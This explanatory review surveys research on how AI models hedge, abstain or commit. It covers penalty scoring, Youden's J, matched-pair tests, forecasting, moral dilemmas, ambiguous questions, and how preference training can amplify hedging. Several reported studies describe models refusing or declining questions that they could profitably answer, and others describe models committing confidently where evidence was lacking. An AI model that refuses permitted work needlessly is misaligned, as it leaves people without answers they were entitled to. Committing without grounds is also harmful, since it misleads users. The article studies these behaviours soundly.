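How often a model seems to hold back depends partly on how researchers ask and what they count. Tak and colleagues let Qwen3-8B answer "Indifferent". Without that option, they would have recorded a choice or an unusable reply. Some researchers count hedging words. Others give the model an explicit option to decline, deduct points for wrong answers, or pair each case that a model should decline with a nearly identical one that it should decide.

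### Counting hedging words

Before chatbots, linguists marked up uncertain language in biomedical papers, and a 2010 competition made hedge detection a standard task for language software, according to *Demands Are All You Need* (2026). That study used GPT-4o-mini to rate three models' answers on a scale from 0 (a direct statement) to 4 (a response that avoids commitment).

A scale like this suits ordinary conversation, where the model has no formal way to decline. But it measures tone, which is a poor indicator of whether an answer contains a decision. When one model was asked for the best programming language for beginners, it replied that the choice "often depends on their goals" but that Python was widely recommended. The reply scored 2, although a beginner would know what to learn. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3 for stating that eating meat is unethical and then criticising itself for leaving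 out the qualifiers.

Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" can also miss a refusal. When Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave Llama 2 moral dilemmas, it often replied "I cannot choose between the two cases", which contains no such word.

Searching for set phrases of refusal is not much more reliable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) graded the same replies with a language model that judged their content and a simple program that searched the first sentence for a phrase of abstention. For one reasoning model, the language-model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase search counted 1%. On a random sample of 240 replies from the paper's main experiment, the language-model grader matched blind labels 97% of the time and the phrase search 84%. An insurer would do best to have a grader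 check whether each reply contains a decision, which gives the commitment rate, and to score tone separately if it matters.

### Offering a way to decline

Abstentions are easier to count when declining is one of the listed options. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test in which models could pick "5" instead of any of four answers. The prompt also told them to be very careful, warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry". A model that picked "5" may have been unsure of the answer, or it may have been following the instruction to be careful. Aggarwal avoided such wording after pilot runs in which an explicit "unknowable" option gave the models a safe answer and suppressed the overconfidence under study.

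Moon measured how large this effect can be by testing twelve versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on 500 factual questions. In the basic prompt, Moon told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and offered 75% of the credit for abstaining. Moon then varied the wording.

| Wording of the prompt | Average abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 20% |
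| Basic prompt plus a request to be brief | 9% |
| Same rule, expressed as points lost for errors | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Basic prompt plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

Even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, the last line of the table raised abstention from 4% to 54%. The effect was smaller on some other models, such as Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), where abstention rose from 16% to 40%. None of these is a frontier model, so the effect sizes may not carry over, but an abstention rate measured with a single prompt depends on the wording as well as the model.

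### Taking off points for errors

An ordinary exam gives nothing for a wrong answer and nothing for a blank, so a guess can only help. Penalty scoring gives 1 point for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, that is, when p > k(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + k) > k, so the model should answer only when

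p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1 the break-even point is 1/2, and with k = 4 it is 4/5.

| Probability of being right | Expected score, k = 1 | Expected score, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model that is 60% sure should answer in the first test and decline in the second. This is the insurer's cost rule with points in place of dollars. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + k, so the ratio of the two losses is 1/(1 + k). The insurer's $5 review and $20 error have a ratio of 1/4, which corresponds to k = 3.

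In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that a test can create the same incentive by giving no penalty for errors and k/(1 + k) of a point for declining. They also argue that the prompt should state the scoring rule. Developers have usually applied penalties only when marking, so the model had no information about the size of the penalty when it answered.

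A single penalty score combines how many questions a model can answer correctly with how well it selects which ones to decline. With a penalty of k = 4 per wrong answer, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per question. A model that can answer only half the questions correctly, and declines the rest, also scores 0.5, but only this second model has shown any ability to decline questions it would get wrong.

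The score on a current leaderboard has the same ambiguity. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, its net score runs from −100 to 100 with no penalty for refusing, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones, so k equals 1. A model that refused every question would also score 0. The leaderboard therefore lists accuracy and a hallucination rate as well. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has the next lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, probably because it declines often rather than because it knows much.

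### Changing the penalty

Researchers can separate a model's knowledge from its judgment by asking the same questions under different penalties. Its knowledge stays the same, so any change in how often it declines comes from the stakes. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, did this with six models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used four-option questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA), a broad test of academic subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science problems (GPQA). The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and instructed the model to score as high as possible. The model could refuse by writing "N".

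In the high-risk settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 89% or 80% sure. In the low-risk settings, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, which lowered the threshold to 20% or 11%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never have refused in these settings.

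The models refused more often as the risk rose, but they still answered far too often when it was high and slightly too rarely when it was low. A later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* gives the refusal rates on GPQA. With 8 points at stake, GPT-4o refused 6% of the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 5%. Even when a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they refused only 7%, 42% and 6%. In the low-risk settings they still refused between 3% and 6%, although guessing would have earned points on average.

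The same three models could calculate expected values. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with four boxes, one of which held a prize, the models refused to open a box at least 93% of the time in the high-risk settings. They used expected values in 95 of 100 sampled outputs on the boxes, but in only 4 of 100 on the exam questions. In one exam output that didn't use them, a model with 95% confidence reasoned that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed a gain of 1, although answering would have earned 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

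Wu and colleagues then split the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate the chance the answer is right, and decide whether to submit it. Listing the steps in one prompt made little difference. Giving each step its own prompt, and passing its result to the next, helped a lot when the penalty for errors was large. The table shows the six models' average score with a penalty of 8 points per error, on a scale where 1 means every answer was right.

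| Method | MMLU | MedQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs stated in the prompt | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 |
| Refusing every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from the scoring rule. Even with separate prompts, the average model would have scored higher on MedQA and GPQA by refusing every question. Separate prompts also lowered scores in the low-risk settings, because the models refused more questions there too. Some of the gain at high risk may therefore come from refusing more overall rather than from better choosing which questions to refuse. Two early reasoning models improved similarly on GPQA but still scored below zero, with o3-mini rising from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23.

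Studies of newer models disagree about whether models abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty as high as 100, where a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Their models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never abstained, even on questions they usually got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide changed very little. Kalai and colleagues, however, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions and found that they abstained more as the penalty rose. They still answered too often, and all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9.

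The way the prompts described the stakes may partly explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues announced a penalty and Kalai and colleagues a reward for abstaining. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini reacts much more to the reward. About 42% of the answers it gave were wrong whether the announced penalty was 1 or 100, but raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. Since a right answer earned only 1 point, a model that maximised its score would have stopped answering altogether at a reward of 40. The framing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Kalai and colleagues saw similar results in a small check with penalties instead of rewards, and the two teams used different models and questions.

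Moon's small models did not abstain more when abstaining earned more credit, as the scoring rule requires. Raising the credit from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it. Moon also checked individual questions for consistency. A model that declines a question when abstaining earns half a point should also decline it when abstaining earns nine tenths, unless its estimate of its own chances has changed. On average the models broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions, and one of them did so on 40%. A model can therefore abstain often without following the stated rule, so Moon wants evaluations to report how often a model abstains, whether that rate responds to the threshold, and which questions the model still answers.

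### Matched pairs and Youden's J

A test of non-commitment should include both decidable and undecidable cases and compare how a model handles the two. A model that refused every question would have beaten most of the models above, but it would be useless to an insurer because it would refer every claim to a person. It would also get full marks on a test with only undecidable cases. A test with only decidable cases would miss the opposite problem, a model that decides every claim, including those that the file cannot settle.

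Youden's J, a measure that dates from 1950, makes the comparison with a subtraction:

J = decline rate on undecidable cases − decline rate on decidable cases

Suppose an insurer takes 100 claims that can each be decided from a dated invoice, and copies each file without the invoice. The model should decide the original claims but decline to decide the copies, either by asking for the invoice or by escalating.

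| Model | Declines copies without invoice | Declines originals | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always decides | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Declines half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Cautious | 90% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Bold | 55% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Discerning | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |

Unlike the share of correct responses, J does not depend on the mix of cases. One of Aggarwal's test sets had 216 unknowable questions and 72 answerable ones. Declining every question in that set would be correct 75% of the time but give a J of 0.

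J also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If a review costs $5, and every copy that the model decides without the invoice costs $20, the cautious model costs $850 over the 200 files and the bold one $1,200, although their J is the same. These totals assume that the models are right about every original they decide, but J does not measure accuracy. A model that decided every original wrongly and declined every copy would have a perfect J of 1. J is therefore best reported with both decline rates and the accuracy of the decisions.

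The two versions of a case need to be nearly identical, because otherwise a model can tell them apart by some irrelevant feature. Aggarwal attached unknowable and answerable questions to the same panel of data, but the word "will" appeared in every unknowable question and in none of the answerable ones. A program that declined every question containing "will" would have scored a perfect J. Aggarwal disclosed this and built another set in which this shortcut fails. Liu and colleagues' benchmark for agents also uses matched pairs.

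Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, paired 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions with copies that differed only in lacking the correct option. GPT-5 solved 98.3% of the originals but abstained on only 88.4% of the copies. A model that never knew the answer might not notice that it was missing, so they also examined just the questions that each model had solved in every run. On the copies of those questions, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%.

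For six of the models, Kim and Jung also varied the penalty between 0.5 and 2 points, which made almost no difference. A model that knows every option is wrong should abstain at any penalty, so this is not necessarily a fault. The instructions mattered more. When the prompt gave the penalty but did not mention that all the options might be wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's error rate on the copies rose from 9% to 31%. Because the models had to choose an option on the originals, the experiment could not detect needless abstention, and a model that always abstained would have looked perfect on the copies.

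Pairs can't be used to determine which cases are undecidable. Removing an invoice or a correct option makes a case clearly undecidable, but for a claim like Snell's, where the dispute is over the meaning of a word, people would first have to agree on whether a model should decide it.

### Forced choices, labels and demands

Many experiments on models' opinions and values don't give the model the option to decline. Oh and Demberg repeated one in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must say who should die, answering only "Case 1" or "Case 2". Llama 2 gave a usable answer to about 80% of 50,000 dilemmas. The analysis excluded the rest as invalid, though many were refusals to choose, which Oh and Demberg consider a good response in principle. A reader who saw only the published preferences would therefore think the model had always chosen.

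Those preferences were also fragile. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always gave an invalid reply or chose "(B)", and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. When they labelled the first option "Case 2", the model strongly favoured whichever option was called "Case 1", regardless of its content. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but every other model they tested also changed its preferences after small edits to the prompt. In scenarios without a dilemma, accuracy stayed high across wordings. As in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, presentation seems to matter most when a model has no clear answer, which is the situation a test of non-commitment examines. Experimenters can at least shuffle the labels and order of the options, and count refusals as results instead of discarding them.

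Open questions avoid the labels, but the answers depend on the tone of the prompt. *Demands Are All You Need*, a school student's first paper, put 100 questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions, for 900 responses. One version invited caveats, one was the bare question, and one demanded "a straight answer" with "No maybes, no qualifiers". On matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work, the average hedging score was 2.38 with the invitation, 1.59 for the bare question and 0.43 with the demand. Answers to factual questions scored close to zero unless the prompt invited caveats. Claude Haiku 4.5 hedged the most of the three models when invited to, scoring 1.99, but all three scored between 0.13 and 0.26 when told not to hedge.

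The drop is too large to be scoring error, even though a human rater matched GPT-4o-mini's score exactly on only 67% of a sample (and came within one point on 92%). Its cause is less clear. *Demands Are All You Need* presents the prompts as differing in how commanding they are, but "no qualifiers" is an instruction not to hedge, so the models may just have followed that instruction. The experiment ran each prompt once, on small models, and used one of them to grade its own answers. It also did not check whether the answers were right, so the results don't show whether the demand removed needless caution or justified doubt.

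## Do models commit too rarely or too often?

Some models commit too rarely, some too often, and some do both. The evidence that they commit too often is stronger, because researchers in several settings have measured how rarely models leave a choice open. The best-documented evidence that they commit too rarely is a handful of forecasts that auditors picked from among one model's worst. In most of these studies, an "ambiguous" question has several possible readings rather than unknown odds.

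### A forecast that ignored its own arithmetic

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, gave agents built on four models 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2025. The agents could search only web pages that the researchers had saved when the questions were new, so they could not look up what happened. One question was whether New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, a post by the company behind the benchmark, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 answered. The model found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million ballots, and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries:

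1.1 million × 1.22 = 1.34 million

It wrote this down, called it "unstable across cycles" and gave turnout a 25% chance of passing 1.3 million, but more than 2 million people voted.

The model was right to treat the ratio as unreliable, since the actual ratio turned out to be above 1.8. But an unstable ratio can be too low as easily as too high. Turnout would pass 1.3 million at any ratio above 1.18, so a model that had a best guess of 1.22 and treated errors in either direction as equally likely should have put the chance slightly above 50%. A forecast of 25% would make sense only if there were some reason to expect unusually low turnout, and FutureSearch mentions none.

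A forecast of 25% commits the model to "no" at odds of three to one, even though it looks cautious. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.131 over all the questions, but scored (1 − 0.25)², or 0.56, on this one because the outcome was "yes". A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Two of the post's other examples are similar. Opus 4.6 worked out how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto but gave this an 8% chance, and the Council adopted one that way in November. The model also noted that escalation creates pressure to talk but gave direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments a 10% chance, and Trump called Maduro that same month. The remaining example fits less well because the model was too confident that something dramatic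 would happen. It gave the Argentine peso an 85% chance of losing at least 8% of its value, but the peso lost about 5%.

These examples do not show how often the model retreats from its own conclusions, because the review covered only forecasts that scored poorly. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 questions, roughly the 5% on which Opus 4.6 scored worst and the 5% on which it did worst compared with the researchers' own stronger system. Even so, they rated most of the forecasts as high quality and found serious reasoning errors in 24. Falling back to "a more conservative prior" after a good forecast was one of several kinds of error, and Liptay and colleagues do not report how many errors were of each kind.

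The same review also found the opposite error. Opus 4.6 gave a 72% chance to a new nationwide strike by Nigerian university lecturers, which did not take place. The forecast relied on a union leader's warning that the next phase would be "total". The leader had also said the union would meet again before deciding. This appeared in the model's research but not in its final reasoning.

Calibration figures are better evidence of a general tendency because they cover all the questions. Liptay and colleagues average the squared gaps between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so a perfect score is zero. Opus 4.6 scored 0.005, GPT-5.4 0.010, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.012 and Grok 4.20 0.003. A score of 0.005 corresponds to a typical gap of about seven percentage points. Squaring hides the direction of the gap, but the researchers also describe the agents' calibration curves as sagging, as human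 forecasters' curves do. A curve that sags below the diagonal means that events happened less often than predicted, so if anything the agents' probabilities were too high, and the New York forecast was an exception.

Low forecasts can also reflect skill. On a later version of the benchmark, which FutureSearch ran from June to August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116 on yes-or-no questions, against 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.137 for GPT-6 Astra at a low effort setting. Opus 5 beat the other models by the widest margins mostly on questions about deadlines, where it correctly doubted that the event would happen in time.

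Even when a forecast is too low, caution may not be the reason. In another post, FutureSearch observes that Opus 4.6 agents expect history to repeat more often than it does. That would explain why the model gave a Brazilian environmental bill only a 30% chance of passing, since the lower house had repeatedly scheduled it but never voted on it. The house passed it shortly before Brazil hosted a climate summit, which the model had overlooked as a motive. The same tendency would explain the high forecast for the Nigerian strike, since earlier warning strikes had usually led to longer ones. It does not explain the New York forecast, where the historical ratio favored "yes".

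### Two patients and a coin

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues tested models on a choice that more evidence would not settle. Each of 14 scenarios described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and the model had to decide which patient should receive the only kidney. The researchers ran the whole set 60 times on each of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the answers with people's judgments of the same scenarios.

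People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models with reported figures did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of how sure anyone was, because they compare many different people with repeated answers from a single model. A second version of the experiment is more informative because each respondent could flip a coin instead of choosing. People used the coin in a wide range of scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it more often than the other models, though still much less than people.

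The wording of the option could have put the models off, so Dickerson and colleagues tried four replacements for the coin:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models still rarely chose to flip a coin, although the wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Removing the record of earlier questions and answers had a small effect on three other models. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then always flipped the coin in two scenarios where the patients differed only in how much they drank. So at least some of the models could use the option when the patients were nearly alike.

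It is harder to say that the models should have chosen the coin flip more often. A coin flip still gives the kidney to somebody, and people spread their flips fairly evenly across the scenarios instead of reserving them for the closest cases, so it isn't clear that models should match the human rate. However, the models' near-unanimous answers obscure how much people disagree about these choices.

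The researchers also trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had flipped the coin. None of the four models had used the coin before training. Afterwards they used it often, but usually not in the same cases as people. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. People's indecision may be hard to predict, since a basic decision tree trained on the same data predicted their decisions about as well as the best of the four models (64% against 66%).

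### Reading between the lines

People also ask models to explain situations that nobody could explain with confidence. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about dating, teachers, bosses and friends. In one, a woman laughs at everything the user says all evening, then leaves without mentioning another meeting. In March 2025 the researchers gave each prompt once to each of GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. Only 9 of the 72 replies acknowledged the doubt, avoided settling on one reading and gave no advice that depended on one.

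The model gave a single account of what had happened in only 29 of the 72 replies, as when Gemini wrote that there was "a strong possibility" that the woman was interested. But 63 replies favoured one reading while using words such as "maybe". Claude did this in 22 of its 24 replies, so counting hedging words would have made it look much less committed than it was.

Yuan and colleagues also counted 63 replies whose advice assumed a particular reading, but their standard seems too strict. When a user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini leaned towards one explanation and recommended a gentle conversation to "remove the ambiguity". The researchers treat this as settling the matter, but the conversation is also how the user would find out which explanation was right, so recommending it doesn't settle the question.

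One researcher did all the coding, with no check on whether a second person would agree, and the published counts are slightly inconsistent. The paper reports 9 open replies, but every Gemini reply, 23 of GPT-4o's and 22 of Claude's showed at least one pattern that should have disqualified them from counting as open, so there could be at most 3. On either count, the models seldom left these questions open.

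A model might do this because it does not notice the ambiguity, or because it notices and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these explanations using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset built from Natural Questions. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on which film the user means. In one test, ten models had to label each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. In another, they only had to answer it, and a separate model, GPT-5-nano, checked whether each reply contained a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models. Youden's J is the first column of figures minus the second.

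| Model | Labels ambiguous questions "ambiguous" | Labels clear questions "ambiguous" | J for labels | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.24 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.18 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.09 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.24 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 0.07 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
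| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 0.02 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the ambiguous questions when asked to look for ambiguity, yet it sought clarification on only about 1 in 300 of them. It also labelled half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell the two kinds apart (third column of figures). Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise more ambiguity than their responses reveal, but these results suggest that they do not recognise it very well. If GPT-4.1 had sought clarification whenever it saw ambiguity, it would have done so unnecessarily for half of the clear questions.

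The second test may also have missed some good behaviour. The models had instructions to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking clarifying questions. A reply that named the actress in each version of *Annie* would have counted as a plain answer, although many users would prefer it to a question. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made most models ask even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, even though no passage could reveal which film the user had in mind. The study appeared in May 2026, but developers have since replaced all ten models.

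### Told to decline when unsure

The clinical registry study, *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), used a more recent model and explicitly told it to decline when it was not confident. The task was to fill in a national registry of heart procedures from the unprocessed medical records of 25 patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones. Two certified professionals had already answered every question independently and agreed on a reference answer for each.

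The models declined 43 of 4,214 questions, or 1%, and got about 9% wrong. Before the study, the professionals had sorted the questions into six categories by how much interpretation they required. The models declined most often in the hardest category, but this increase was much smaller than the increase in errors. They were 96% accurate on questions about whether a patient had received a certain drug or suffered a certain event, and declined 0.2% of them. Accuracy was 62% on questions about when something had happened, and the models declined 4.9% of those.

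The problem is clearer on individual questions. The published figures imply that the system gave the reason for the procedure, which the registry required, for all 25 patients and was right about three. It also gave an arrival time for all 25 and was right about five. It did better on a question about planned bypass surgery, declining 6 times out of 24 and getting 17 of its 18 answers right. That question accounts for about a seventh of all the times the system declined to answer.

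Most of this doubt came from conflicting records. For example, a triage note, an ambulance handover and a nurse's intake form can each give a different arrival time. The two professionals agreed on about 98% of all answers, so a careful reader could usually find the right one. But Matheson and colleagues did not record agreement for each category, and it may have been lower on the hardest questions. The switch from one model to the other may also partly explain the change in how often the models declined. Two of the researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it.

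### When no reading is the right one

Words like "qualified" and "harmful" may have several legitimate meanings. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that models do a distinct kind of damage when they settle on one meaning and bypass the people who would normally argue about it. They exclude words that have one clearly correct meaning in context. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible contains passages that might qualify, so a plain "yes" or "no" hides that it is a borderline case. Similarly, a manager who asks a model for the most qualified applicant may get a name without learning that the model ranked productivity above teamwork.

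People settle contested meanings too, as the district court did with "landscaping" in Snell's case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. Models are cheap and always available, so one system's tendencies affect a huge number of decisions. Users may accept a model's polished reply as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague. And a model's interpretation usually lacks the safeguards of a court, which follows a known procedure and publishes reasons that a higher court can reject.

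Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment in which several models applied rules written by Anthropic to the same scenarios. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what would benefit humanity. The experimenters proposed tightening the rules, or the way models interpret them, so that the models would agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that agreement could be worse than disagreement, because it would make one moral position look like the only reasonable one.

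The argument is conceptual and does not establish how often models cause this kind of harm. The paper accepts that a model must often choose a reading to be useful. The school district, for example, had to keep or remove each book. For borderline cases, the paper suggests that the model could briefly explain why either reading is plausible. That would help an insurer only if the explanation went to someone who then had to decide.

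### What separates the cases?

Opus 4.6 gave 25% to the New York turnout and 72% to the Nigerian strike on the same benchmark, with the same prompt and answer format. So neither the model nor the answer format is enough to determine whether an answer errs towards caution or boldness.

Giving a model the option to decline can have a large effect or almost none. Five versions of an indecision option made little difference to most of the models in the kidney study, and a standing instruction to decline when unsure led to only 1% of answers being declined in the registry. But restating the option in a single line made Moon's small models abstain on most questions. No experiment has yet compared these designs on the same models and questions.

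The task also matters, as Su and Cardie showed by having models both label and answer the same questions. Their labelling prompt listed the signs of ambiguity, though, so the prompt itself may have caused some of the models' doubts. Whether a user tells a story in the first or third person might matter too. Yuan and colleagues found that models built on the user's own interpretation in 13 of 36 replies to first-person prompts and 7 of 36 replies to third-person ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

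No study has isolated the effect of the type of doubt. Models committed readily when values conflicted (the kidney study), when other people's intentions were unknown (the social prompts), when details were missing (AmbigQA), and when records conflicted (the registry). This suggests that the type of doubt does not determine whether they commit too rarely or too often. It may still affect how often they decline, since that varied between categories in the registry, but those categories also differed in difficulty.

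The idea that the form of the answer matters is also conjecture. A model can partly back away from its conclusion when it gives a probability, but not when it has to name a patient. This might be why the clearest retreats come from forecasting. A simple test would be to ask one group of agents for the probability that turnout would pass 1.3 million and another for a "yes" or "no". If the second group mostly answered "yes", the retreat would come from turning a conclusion into a number.

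Models from the same developer sometimes behave alike across studies. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the coin more than the other models in the kidney study and asked the most clarifying questions about ambiguous queries. In Wu and colleagues' exam experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more often than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Haiku asked about clear questions slightly more often than about ambiguous ones, which suggests a general habit of asking rather than good judgement about when to ask. The pattern also does not hold for newer Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 rarely declined in the registry, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than GPT-5 on Kim and Jung's problems with no correct option.

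Training might explain such differences, but the researchers cited here have only speculated about it. FutureSearch suspects that preference training discourages models from stating strong conclusions, while Su and Cardie suspect that it discourages them from admitting doubt.

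## Does training for caution make models hedge?

Training can make a model hedge more or less, depending on which answers it rewards, so FutureSearch and Su and Cardie could both be right about preference training. In a recent experiment, a model used more than twice as many hedges after training on the preferences of model judges. But among models from 2023 and earlier, those trained on human preferences sounded more certain than the others. Chatbot training also seems to make models favour inaction in moral dilemmas, though recommending inaction is still a choice.

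### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and usually trains it first on examples of good conversations. Preference training comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a person or another model.
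2. The developer trains a separate reward model to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

For a prompt x, a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d))

Here r is the score, and σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) converts the gap g between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over many pairs.

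Suppose raters compare "The policy covers this claim" with "The policy may cover this claim", and pick the plain version a fraction q of the time. If the reward model scores the plain version higher by g, its average loss is

−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log σ(−g)

This is lowest when σ(g) = q, so g = log(q / (1 − q)). If raters pick the plain version 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.20.

The last step can turn that small gap, g, into a strong tendency. The developer maximises the average score minus the drift, weighted by β. The best possible result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales. The odds of a plain answer therefore rise by a factor of e^(g/β). The table shows how often a model would give the plain answer if it originally gave each version half the time.

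| Raters who pick the plain version | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when β is 1 and exaggerates it when β is smaller. This also applies when raters prefer hedging, so raters who picked the hedged version 55% of the time could produce a model that hedges 88% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and scores also depend on accuracy, length and other factors. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, has the same optimum but trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

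The example assumes that raters like or dislike hedging regardless of the claim. If they preferred hedges on doubtful claims and plain answers on clear ones, the model could learn to tell the two apart, as an insurer would want. But raters who cannot check an answer must judge it mostly by how it sounds.

### Model judges and human raters

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether model judges reward hedging. They took 96 answers about images from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, and rewrote them without changing what they claimed. They changed "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". The average score rose with all three judges, from 2.19 to 2.35 with Claude Opus 5, from 2.13 to 2.29 with GPT-5.5 and from 2.38 to 2.58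 with Gemini-3.8-Flash. Because the rewrites added stock phrases as well as hedges, the judges may have been rewarding the phrases.

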